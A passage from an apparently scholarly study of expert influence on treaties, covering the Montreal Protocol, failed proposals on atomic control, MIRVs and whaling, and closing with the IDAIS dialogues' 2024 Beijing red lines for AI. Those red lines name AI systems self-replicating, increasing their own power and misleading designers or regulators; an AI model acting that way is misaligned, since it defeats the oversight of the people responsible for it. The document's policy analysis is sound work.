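UNEP's workshops then turned to what governments could do. Participants at a meeting in Rome in May 1986 examined production, uses and the cost of controls, but made little progress because they disagreed about the data. A second meeting that September in Leesburg, Virginia, compared ways of limiting CFCs. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled it in his memoir *Ozone Diplomacy* as the point when opponents began to work together. Officials, scientists and industry representatives could discuss options there without defending a formal position, much as participants could at Pugwash.

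On 3 November 1986 the US State Department circulated its principles for a protocol, which called for a freeze, then scheduled cuts leading to the near elimination of CFCs, with regular reviews of the science. The European Community was willing to consider a freeze on two chemicals, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Delegations defended their positions with different forecasts, and it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about chemistry or had assumed different emissions.

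At UNEP's request, modellers met in Würzburg, West Germany, in April 1987 to compare their models' predictions for the same set of control policies. Given the same emissions, the models produced similar results. They predicted that ozone would continue to decline if governments froze only CFC-11 and CFC-12, because other CFCs and the halons would keep adding chlorine and bromine. Halons are bromine compounds used to put out fires, and bromine destroys ozone more efficiently than chlorine does.

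Later that month, negotiators in Geneva began to accept a longer list of chemicals. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian microbiologist who headed UNEP, told them that scientific disagreement was no longer a reason to oppose controls. The Würzburg comparison is the clearest example in this case of an expert finding changing what governments negotiated. It affected which chemicals the treaty covered, but it could not determine how large the cuts should be.

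### The final bargain

The final figure of 50 percent was a compromise between the American demand for near elimination and European resistance to going far beyond a freeze. No model showed that a 50 percent reduction would be safe. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had calculated that emissions would have to fall by about 85 percent just to stop chlorine from building up.

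The protocol required industrial countries to hold their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to half from July 1998. It froze halon use from 1992. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could delay these steps by ten years. The Soviet Union won permission to finish factories already in its five-year plan, and the European Community could meet the consumption limits as a single unit. The treaty would take effect once 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, and its parties would then stop buying the chemicals from countries outside it.

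Most of these terms came from ordinary bargaining. Unusually, the preamble committed governments to "precautionary measures", with the eventual aim of eliminating the substances as scientific knowledge developed. Governments had agreed to act before the proof was complete and to adjust the treaty as the evidence changed.

### Weights in the annex

Some CFCs do more damage per tonne than others. Atmospheric scientists had already developed a measure for comparing them, the ozone-depletion potential. They used models to estimate how much ozone a kilogram of a substance would eventually destroy and divided this by the figure for a kilogram of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has a value of 1.

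How much ozone a kilogram of a substance destroys depends on how much chlorine or bromine it contains, how long it lasts and where it breaks down. Molecules of CFC-113 and CFC-11 each carry three chlorine atoms, but CFC-113 is heavier, so a kilogram of it contains only about 73 percent as much chlorine. CFC-113 also lasts longer in the air, which makes up part of the difference, and negotiators gave it a weight of 0.8. They listed CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114 at 1.0 and CFC-115 at 0.6, and gave the halons separate values of up to 10.

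Annex A gives these weights, and Article 3 requires each government to multiply its figures by them and add the results. The treaty limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The American negotiators had proposed almost the same formula, according to a February 1987 position paper that Haas cites.

Suppose a country had the following figures, in tonnes, for 1986.

| Substance | Produced | Imported | Exported | Consumption | Weight | Weighted tonnes |
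|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 4,500 | 0 | 500 | 4,000 | 1.0 | 4,000 |
| CFC-12 | 6,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| CFC-113 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0.8 | 2,000 |
| Total | 11,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 11,500 | | 11,000 |

The country's baseline is 11,000 weighted tonnes. The 20 percent cut lowers the limit to 8,800, and the 50 percent cut lowers it to 5,500. The country can meet the lower limit without halving its use of each chemical. If its electronics factories need CFC-113 as a solvent, it can keep using all 2,500 tonnes, which count as 2,000 weighted tonnes. That leaves 3,500 weighted tonnes for the other two chemicals combined, down from 9,000, a cut of about 61 percent.

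This flexibility helped produce the agreement. According to Benedick, Japan worried about losing CFC-113, which its electronics industry used heavily, and was more willing to accept the longer list once it could make deeper cuts elsewhere. The weights let negotiators limit the chemicals' combined effect instead of settling a dispute about each one. They put halons in a separate group so a country could not exchange cuts in halons for cuts in CFCs.

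The parties noted in the annex that the weights were estimates and would be reviewed periodically. In later assessments, CFC-12's weight is roughly three-quarters of CFC-11's, but the parties have left its legal value at 1.0. Once a scientific estimate becomes a treaty rule, governments and companies base their plans on it, and a small improvement in accuracy may not justify changing it.

### Haas's case for an epistemic community

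Haas interviewed more than 35 people between 1988 and 1990 and used documents from UNEP and the State Department. He argues that an epistemic community gathered information, gave it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Some members persuaded individuals, while others gained control of the offices that decisions passed through. He thinks they most affected the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the conditions other governments and companies faced. He claims that this affected when and how strictly countries regulated CFCs.

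Good evidence supports parts of this account. The scientists shared a causal theory and standards for testing it, and most of those who spoke publicly on policy wanted controls. They also had better access to officials in Washington than in London or Paris. Britain opposed deep cuts in 1987 but changed its position after a group of British scientists reported to the government in 1987 and 1988. This fits Haas's prediction that states change position when experts reach the people in charge. However, the British scientists published their second report after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, so better evidence could have persuaded the government no matter who delivered it.

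A greater difficulty is deciding who belonged to the community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's account, lists the scientists Molina, Rowland, McElroy, Watson and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick, the chief American negotiator, was a member, it is almost true by definition that the community influenced the American position. Other American officials wanted weaker controls, and in 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The more interesting question is why Benedick and Negroponte adopted the scientists' view and could make it government policy despite this opposition.

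Nobody can see ozone or feel its loss, so without the chemists of 1974 governments would not have known there was anything to negotiate about. But this does not show that a community of experts determined the terms agreed in 1987.

### Litfin on framing and Parson on assessments

Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that agreement on the facts produced agreement on policy. Governments had access to the same reports in 1987, but some wanted to eliminate CFCs and others wanted little more than a freeze. She attributes much of the influence to "knowledge brokers", people at agencies such as the EPA who turned research into language that officials could use. They chose which findings to emphasise and often went further than the scientists, many of whom were reluctant to recommend a policy.

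The EPA's analysts reached their 85 percent figure by asking how far emissions had to fall to stabilise chlorine in the atmosphere. The amount of chlorine is much simpler to calculate than ozone loss, because it stops rising when emissions fall to the rate at which natural processes remove it. A forecast of ozone loss depends on more than a hundred reactions, which critics could question one by one. The analysts could therefore call for deep cuts without a new discovery and without relying on the weakest part of the science.

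Litfin also thinks the Antarctic ozone hole mattered more than negotiators admitted. Officially they set it aside because its cause was unknown, and the models at Würzburg did not include it. But it showed that the atmosphere could change suddenly in a way nobody had foreseen, which made waiting for proof seem reckless. This is plausible but hard to test, because delegates who said they were ignoring the hole left little evidence of how it affected them.

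Her argument is less convincing on the treaty's scope. The European Community's negotiators moved away from its position on which chemicals to include after Würzburg. Analysts could frame the models' results in different ways, but once every group had found that a freeze on two chemicals was inadequate, it would have been difficult to present it as adequate.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that individual studies and prominent scientists had less effect on the negotiations than many accounts suggest, because opponents could always quote another study or another scientist. He argues that an authoritative official assessment could settle certain points for negotiators even while research on them continued. He therefore gives more credit to the 1985 assessment and its successors than to the people who campaigned for controls.

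The chronology partly supports Parson. Rowland had argued for a ban since 1974, but international talks made little progress until governments had a joint assessment. However, the British discovery in Antarctica became public in the same period, so it is hard to separate its effect from the assessment's. Parson and Haas are also partly describing the same people, since Watson led the assessment and appears in the chart of Haas's community. They disagree about whether Watson's personal contacts or the process he organised had more effect. The process seems to better explain the list of chemicals and their weights, because those terms resemble the content of the reports and meetings.

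### American pressure and DuPont

The United States had its own reasons to want a treaty. Its companies had already lost most of their aerosol market, while European companies had kept much of theirs. An environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984 and won a timetable for deciding on further limits, so American producers could expect new rules at home with or without a treaty. If regulation was coming, they preferred rules that also applied to their foreign competitors.

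Congress added a threat in 1987, when Senator John Chafee introduced bills that would have controlled CFCs and restricted imports from countries that did not. At a hearing that May, Benedick agreed when Chafee asked whether the bills helped in the negotiations. European governments had to consider what they might lose by refusing a treaty.

American pressure only partly explains what happened in Europe. West Germany was moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000, under pressure from its own public and politicians. The Community drafted its positions in a committee of the past, present and future chairs of its environment ministers. According to Haas, stricter proposals became easier when Britain rotated off this committee in mid-1987, although Britain could still block a decision in the full group.

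Industry began to change its position in 1986, when DuPont and an American association of CFC producers and users said they would accept international limits. DuPont's larger concern was probably the prospect of strict rules in the United States alone. Parson finds little evidence for the common explanation that the company already had substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. DuPont had largely stopped its research on alternatives around 1980, and in 1986 it said it would need about five years to bring them to market.

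In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) thinks that accounts centred on governments underestimate the role of companies. He accepts that regulation pushed them to innovate, but points out that the solution was mainly technological, which gave firms a central part in deciding what was possible. A treaty could set a date for eliminating a refrigerant, but chemical companies knew best whether a replacement would be ready by then.

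DuPont's conduct in March 1988 allows a comparison of scientific and commercial motives. Early that month its chairman, Richard Heckert, rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, because he did not think the evidence required it. The Ozone Trends Panel, whose members included DuPont's main scientific adviser on CFCs, Mack McFarland, reported on 15 March. Nine days later the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. The panel had provided new evidence during those three weeks, with no change in the market for substitutes. DuPont was able to act on that evidence partly because the Montreal Protocol already led it to expect a shrinking market for CFCs and customers for their replacements.

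This supports Haas's claim that scientists influenced DuPont, but more for the tightening after 1987 than for the treaty itself. In the original negotiations, scientists and official assessments supplied the reason for a treaty, its list of chemicals and the method of counting them. Governments probably would not have agreed on a 50 percent cut without American pressure and industry's acceptance, and neither would have arisen without the science.

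### Expert panels and the London meeting

Article 6 of the protocol requires the parties to review its controls in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each review, but the article does not oblige them to follow the experts' advice.

The parties can act on a review unusually quickly. They can change the weights or deepen the cuts for a chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment". If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it. The original text also required that majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which governments must ratify. Because states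 had agreed in advance to let later evidence change their obligations, adjustments avoided the ratification delay that has kept the nuclear test ban treaty out of force.

UNEP organised four panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, which reported in 1989. The scientists found that the Antarctic hole would persist even if every country complied with the 1987 limits, because chlorine would continue to rise. They concluded that the parties would have to eliminate CFCs and control other chlorine compounds. The technology panel, which included engineers from companies that used CFCs, judged that industry could eliminate nearly all CFCs by 2000. Electronics manufacturers, for example, were learning to clean circuit boards with water or citrus-based solvents, or to avoid the need for cleaning.

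Parson regards this kind of technical assessment as one of the main reasons for the treaty's later success. Officials could not judge on their own whether a company was exaggerating the difficulty of replacing a solvent, but an engineer from a company that had already replaced it could tell them. Panel members also returned to their firms knowing what their competitors had achieved, which made further reductions easier.

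In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production and consumption of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and of halons too except for essential uses. They added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by amendment. The panels could not resolve the objection of China and India, which had refused to join a treaty that would make them pay for new technology. The parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries cover poorer countries' extra costs. Two years later in Copenhagen, they brought the CFC deadline forward from 2000 to 1996.

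In London, the parties agreed to what the American negotiators had wanted in 1986, within three years of accepting half as much. More alarming evidence, better substitutes and public concern all contributed, and the review clause gave governments an occasion to respond to all three together. The disarmament treaties had nothing comparable. The ABM Treaty was reviewed regularly, but not by independent experts.

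The panels still do much of this work. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes how the technology and economics panel, now a single body, gave delegates its first estimate of the money the fund would need. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, governments meeting in Kigali in November agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. They also asked the scientific panel to investigate why measurements show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the air than countries' reports can account for.

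### Recovery by 2026

The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen roughly a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared since about 2000. The 2022 assessment, the last published in full, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) presents the executive summary of the next assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

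The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, ranked the next year's hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 9.6 million square miles. An unusually strong polar vortex had kept the air cold enough for ozone destruction over a larger area. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had been at their 2000 levels.

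The treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals, and this may delay the ozone layer's recovery. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments allowed this use because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Emissions have turned out to be a larger problem than they expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that feedstocks and space debris together could postpone full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

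Scientists could miss such problems if they lose the means to measure them. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At Kigali, governments discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South. They agreed that the gaps were important but could not agree on terms for the host countries, and adopted no decision.

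## Why some expert proposals never became binding rules

The test ban, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol all became law, although the test ban left out underground tests and the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. Studying only successes can make experts seem more important than they were. Suppose governments consider 100 proposals for international rules, and organised experts support 80 of them. If 8 of those 80 and 2 of the other 20 become law, the success rate is 10 percent with or without expert support. But a historian who studies only the ten laws will find experts behind eight of them and may conclude that the experts made the difference.

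Research on epistemic communities is exposed to selection bias because, as Cross observes, most of it consists of single case studies of scientists. There are useful exceptions. In the special issue edited by Haas, Ethan Kapstein examined how central bankers in the 1980s agreed on a single standard for the capital that international banks must hold. He did not argue that the bankers were an epistemic community, and he attributed the agreement to the power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain. Evangelista designed his research on Soviet policy to include issues with and without the involvement of foreign scientists and activists, and both successes and failures, as he explains in a note to *The paradox of state strength* (1995).

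Experts who were organised and were heard still failed to get the rule they wanted, or got it too late, in three cases: the 1946 United Nations debate on international control of atomic energy, the superpowers' 1970 discussions of missiles with multiple warheads, and the whaling commission's decades of regulation. These cases show that a condition such as access to officials is not enough by itself. They can't be used to estimate how often experts fail, because they too were chosen for their outcome.

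### A world authority for atomic energy

In June 1945, before the United States used the atomic bomb, a group of physicists under James Franck warned that the country could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that an arms race would follow. Eugene Rabinowitch, later a founder of Pugwash, wrote much of their report. The following January, the United Nations General Assembly set up an atomic energy commission in its first resolution. It asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

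Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led the committee that prepared the American proposal. He relied on a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a large federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, supplied much of the board's technical reasoning. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone would fail because the same materials and plants could be used for power or for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess which a government intended. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants itself. Any country operating such a plant would then be in violation, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge its intent.

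President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to eliminate their weapons before anyone discussed controls. The two governments repeated this argument about order in the test ban talks a decade later.

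The plan got further than many expert proposals. The American government adopted it, with Baruch's changes, and in December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority was not enough, because no control system could work without Soviet consent. Talks continued until 1948, when the Security Council only passed the commission's reports to the General Assembly. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

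Baruch's veto clause gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to refuse, and some historians doubt that Washington was making a serious offer. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1961 that the plan had great merits but that Stalin's government, which expected to lose most votes at the United Nations, was bound to reject parts of it. The scientists' original version would probably have failed too, because it still required Stalin to open his country to a foreign authority and abandon a bomb project he was already rushing, while the Americans kept the knowledge of how to build bombs.

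### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. MIRVs could overwhelm missile defences and threaten an opponent's missiles in their silos.

Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys 500 and has none left, while its victim still has 500. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. A missile with *w* warheads can destroy *w*/*k* enemy missiles, where *k* is the number of warheads aimed at each silo, so striking first becomes attractive once *w* is larger than *k*. By the standard of strategic stability, MIRVs (multiple warheads on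 one missile that can each be aimed at a different target) were therefore at least as dangerous as the defences they were meant to defeat.

Scientists who opposed missiles with multiple warheads also had little time. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Flight tests were much easier to observe from a distance, so governments could check a ban without inspectors if they agreed on it before either side had finished testing. The United States began flight tests in August 1968. George Rathjens and Jack Ruina, who had both argued against missile defences in Moscow, called for a halt, and Paul Doty and other scientists made the case to Kissinger, their former colleague in the Soviet-American study group. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both governments to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons, but the resolution did not bind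 the president.

That month both governments proposed a ban on MIRVs at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Both versions prohibited deployment. The American version also prohibited testing and required on-site inspection but allowed production, while the Soviet version prohibited production but allowed testing. The Americans had already done much of their testing, so their ban would have kept the Soviet Union behind. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV and wanted the freedom to catch up. Critics have suspected ever since that each side wrote its offer expecting the other to refuse. The proposal had reached the second stage of uptake in both capitals, but in incompatible versions.

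The United States began deploying MIRVs in June 1970. The interim agreement that accompanied the ABM Treaty in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads, and the Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs the following year. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world with MIRVs. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned them on land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

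### The whaling quotas

Governments signed a whaling convention in 1946, and from 1949 a commission with its own scientific committee met to set catch limits. In *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, Andresen (1993) recounts how three scientists arrived at the first Antarctic quota, 16,000 "blue whale units" a year, which was little more than a guess. One of them recalled that the others were pleased he had suggested 16,000 instead of 15,000 or 20,000, because "It looked more reliable."

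The whaling quota was counted in units, each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. A quota of 16,000 units allowed 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales or any equivalent mixture. These weights came from pre-war agreements among companies and measured how much oil each species yielded, so the quota did nothing to protect a species that was becoming rare. The Montreal Protocol later added up CFCs by a similar method, but weighted them by their damage to the ozone layer.

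During the 1950s most members of the scientific committee came to think the quota was too high, but they found it hard to say by how much. They had plenty of figures on catches and ships, but according to UW Press' *Science, Whaling, and International Conservation* (2014), they did not know how many fin whales were left, how fast they reproduced or at what age they started. The commission left the quota largely unchanged.

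The convention also made strict limits difficult to adopt. A change needed a three-quarters majority, and it did not bind any government that objected. The commission could not divide the quota among countries or restrict the number of factory ships, so each fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the quota ran out. Andresen finds that for most of this period, no decision went beyond what the least willing whaling country would accept.

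In 1961 the commission appointed three scientists, later four, from countries that did not hunt whales in the Antarctic. They provided the specific figures that the commission's own committee had not, but at first the commission did not follow them. The chairman of the scientific committee threatened to resign. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which had supplied one of the independent scientists, warned that it would stop cooperating if governments used the findings only to deplete whales more efficiently. By 1965 the catch had fallen to 4,500 units, and the fleets could not find enough whales to fill even their reduced quotas. The commission first set a quota below the scientists' estimate of what the whales could sustain in 1967. Andresen thinks better advice helped, but the shortage of whales mattered at least as much.

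In 1974 the commission adopted a procedure that sorted whale stocks by their condition and set limits accordingly. Many governments that did not hunt whales then joined, and in 1982 they voted to reduce all commercial quotas to zero. The FAO had said there seemed to be no scientific justification for a worldwide halt, while other scientists, including Sidney Holt, supported one. Andresen considers the decision mainly political, although he admits he may be biased because he is Norwegian and Norway opposed it. The scientific committee later agreed on a new method for calculating safe catches, but most governments still refused to allow any. *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) similarly describes a conflict over values that pushed scientific advice aside.

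Whalers had ignored the scientists' advice because they found it too strict, and many scientists later lost the support of whaling's opponents, who thought them too lenient. M. J. Peterson adds in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* that American efforts to make countries comply were central to both the 1974 and the 1982 decisions. The United States could cut the fishing rights of countries that defied the commission, a power no scientific committee had.

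### Believers and blockers

James Sebenius wrote *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation* for the issue edited by Haas, but he disagreed with much of the approach. He describes an epistemic community as a coalition of "believers" who care more about getting a policy adopted than about material gain. To succeed, they must grow into a winning coalition by persuading, outvoting or compensating anyone able to block the policy. In his view, experts ultimately exert influence through bargaining, yet the theory of epistemic communities contains almost no account of how bargaining works.

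In negotiation analysis, an agreement is possible only if every necessary party expects to do at least as well with it as without it. Experts can widen the range of possible agreements by changing what people expect from having a deal or from having none.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a whaling company earns $10 million a year without strict quotas and would earn $4 million a year with them. Its ships will last 20 years. If its owners think whales are plentiful, they expect $200 million without quotas and $80 million with them, so they reject quotas. A biologist then convinces them that unrestricted hunting will wipe out the whales in five years. They now expect only $50 million without quotas, so they accept quotas. But owners whose ships will last only five years compare $50 million with $20 million and still reject quotas, even if they believe the biologist.

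Britain and Norway had old whaling ships, while Japan and the Soviet Union were expanding their fleets with new ones. But the two expanding countries did not push for restraint, because they expected to win a growing share of a total quota that had not been divided among countries. Sebenius complains that many theories address only whether states cooperate and so leave out disputes about who gets what. The whaling countries finally agreed on national quotas in the early 1960s, when most of them no longer found Antarctic whaling profitable and sold their shares to Japan and the Soviet Union.

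His account fits the failure of atomic control best. The believers won over most of the UN commission and, in part, the American government, but the Soviet Union, the one government that could block the plan, expected to do better by building its own bomb. Technical arguments were unlikely to change that. However, one can find a blocking coalition behind almost any failure after the fact, so the explanation is most convincing when one can identify the blockers and their alternatives before the vote, as one could in 1946.

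### Open doors and closed states

Evangelista's chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) sets out to explain why foreign scientists and activists had influence in the Soviet Union. Theorists of the 1970s had assumed that such people would have most influence in democracies and least over military policy. In a centralised state, there are few ways to reach the leadership, and officials control access. But once an idea reaches the top leader, few people can obstruct it. In an open state such as the United States, scientists can approach legislators, officials and newspapers freely, but so can their opponents.

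Documents that Evangelista found in the Communist Party's archives show how closely officials controlled scientists' involvement in arms control. On 5 January 1960 Joseph Rotblat proposed a Pugwash meeting in Geneva to help the official test ban talks. Three weeks later the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and the committee's Secretariat took up the question on 23 February. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that this closed system could also favour reformers, because they supplied information and ideas that it had few other ways to obtain.

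The theory also predicts that when a closed state opens up, scientists can promote their proposals more freely but have less success in getting them carried out. *The paradox of state strength* reports this pattern for arms control in the Soviet Union and then Russia after 1989. Access to leaders was no longer scarce, but a leader's order no longer ensured that a policy would be carried out. Eduard Shevardnadze, the former foreign minister, remarked that directives work only on people tied to the centre by shared interests or by "bonds of obedience and fear".

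In *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*, Risse avoids some of the selection bias by following similar ideas into several countries. European peace researchers and Social Democrats developed the idea of "common security", which held that neither bloc could be safe unless the other felt safe too. Soviet analysts learned of it partly through an international commission under the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. Gorbachev used very similar language in February 1986 and announced large unilateral troop cuts in December 1988. In the United States, liberal arms control specialists lost influence when Reagan was elected, and they failed to obtain a test ban or deep nuclear cuts. They helped preserve existing agreements, but Risse doubts that they deserve the main credit for that.

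Gorbachev was also a new leader looking for advice from outside the military. A centralised state may act quickly on an idea, but only if its leader wants new ideas, and Stalin did not in 1946. Evangelista's theory therefore explains why scientists had no good way to reach the Soviet leadership, but it does not show that better access would have helped.

The theory is more useful for the American side of the MIRV case. The scientists could talk to Kissinger and the Senate, but the armed forces could defend a weapon they had already tested and wanted to deploy. Yet the theory cannot explain why the same negotiations produced strict limits on missile defences, since the two governments and many of the scientists were the same in both disputes. Missile defences had angered people in the suburbs and Congress had doubts about them, and each side could keep the site it cared about. MIRVs met no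 such public opposition, they worked, and the United States was ahead. Bargaining explains that difference better than the structure of either state.

### Where the chain breaks

Löblová asks whether the experts failed to spread their views, reach decision-makers or persuade them. She adds that rival groups may have defeated them, conditions may have been unfavourable, or officials may have felt no need for advice. At the European level, specialists in health technology assessment had an active network and support in the European Commission, but national governments guarded their control over health spending. A 2011 directive set up a permanent network, which became a formal gathering of ministry officials.

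She was writing in 2018, just after the Commission had proposed a law on the subject, and the European Union adopted that law in 2021. Whether a proposal counts as a failure can therefore depend on when someone records it. The MIRV ban written into a treaty in 1993 raises a similar difficulty.

The table applies Löblová's three tasks to each failure.

| Case | A definite proposal to spread? | Access to those who decided? | Persuasion? |
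|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, United States | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though Baruch changed the plan |
| Atomic control, Soviet Union | Yes | Little beyond official delegates | No |
| MIRV ban, United States | Yes, a halt to testing | Yes | Not enough to stop the programme |
| Whaling quota, 1950s | No agreed figure | Yes | No |
| Whaling quota, early 1960s | Yes | Yes | Only as whales ran out |

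Her approach fits the early whaling case best because the point of failure changed over time. In the 1950s, a government that wanted to follow the scientists would not have known what number to choose. The independent committee solved that problem, and whaling countries' interests then became the main obstacle. Neither bargaining nor poor communication alone explains both problems. For the other two cases, the chain mostly shows where to look for an explanation. It places the failure over MIRVs at persuasion, but explaining why persuasion failed still requires considering the military's interests and the American lead.

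### Which predictions suffer

Expert agreement looks much weaker in these cases than the theory suggests. In the autumn of 1946, the UN commission's scientific committee, which included Soviet members, found no technical reason to think that atomic control was impossible, but this did not bring the governments closer. In the 1950s, most of the whaling commission's scientists agreed that the quota was too high. Expert agreement may still improve a proposal's chances, but it was not enough in either case.

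Access to decision-makers also does little to explain which proposals became binding. Few scientists have had easier access to a senior official than Doty had to Kissinger. Adler and Haas also expected a state to use its power on behalf of experts who had gained influence within it. The United States did this in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, but could not overcome one determined refusal. American power was more effective on whaling rules, where the countries under pressure had valuable fishing rights to lose.

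Haas expects leaders to turn to experts when they do not understand a problem. This prediction should be narrowed, because uncertainty seems to help experts only when officials have a question that the experts can answer. In whaling, the scientists were uncertain too, and companies could treat their doubts as a reason to keep hunting.

Timing is the explanation that best fits these cases, although early influence was not always to the scientists' credit. As the theory predicts, the chance to ban missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) shrank with each successful test. The whale scientists' most lasting contribution was the first number they gave, before anyone had settled on another. Their guess of 16,000 blue whale units guided Antarctic whaling for well over a decade, long after most of their colleagues had concluded that it was too high.

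## AI scientists' proposals and what governments have agreed

Some AI scientists have tried to reach governments before officials had settled views about advanced AI. In October 2023, shortly before the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety, researchers from China, the United States, Britain and other countries met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. In their statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they asked for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI. Their meetings became the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua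 experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far.

Like the early Pugwash conferences, the dialogues bring together scientists from rival powers and end with a signed statement, but their membership is less purely academic. IDAIS's history of the dialogues, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists signatories from companies such as ByteDance, Zhipu and Anthropic, as well as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

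### The Beijing red lines

The second dialogue took place in Beijing in March 2024. In the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024), participants wrote that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, presents the dialogues as a successor to Pugwash, which he credits with influencing the test ban, the ABM Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. His claim about Pugwash's influence is stronger than the evidence supports, especially for the test ban, whose text owed little to Pugwash.

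The scientists proposed five red lines, limits on AI that nobody should ever cross. No AI system should:

- have the capacity to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped, a rule that also covers building other systems at least as capable;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention;
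- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross, or was likely to cross, any of the other lines.

Three of the lines prohibit an ability rather than an act. A developer would break the rule on cyberattacks by building a model that could carry one out, even if it never did. Regulators could therefore test for a violation before anyone was harmed, but someone would first have to define words such as "unduly" and "substantially". The scientists recognised this and asked for ways to put the lines into practice before any system was likely to cross them.

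The scientists also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and the largest training runs. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met global standards. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The list was explicitly incomplete. It did not cover autonomous weapons or decisions to launch nuclear weapons, two subjects on which governments later acted.

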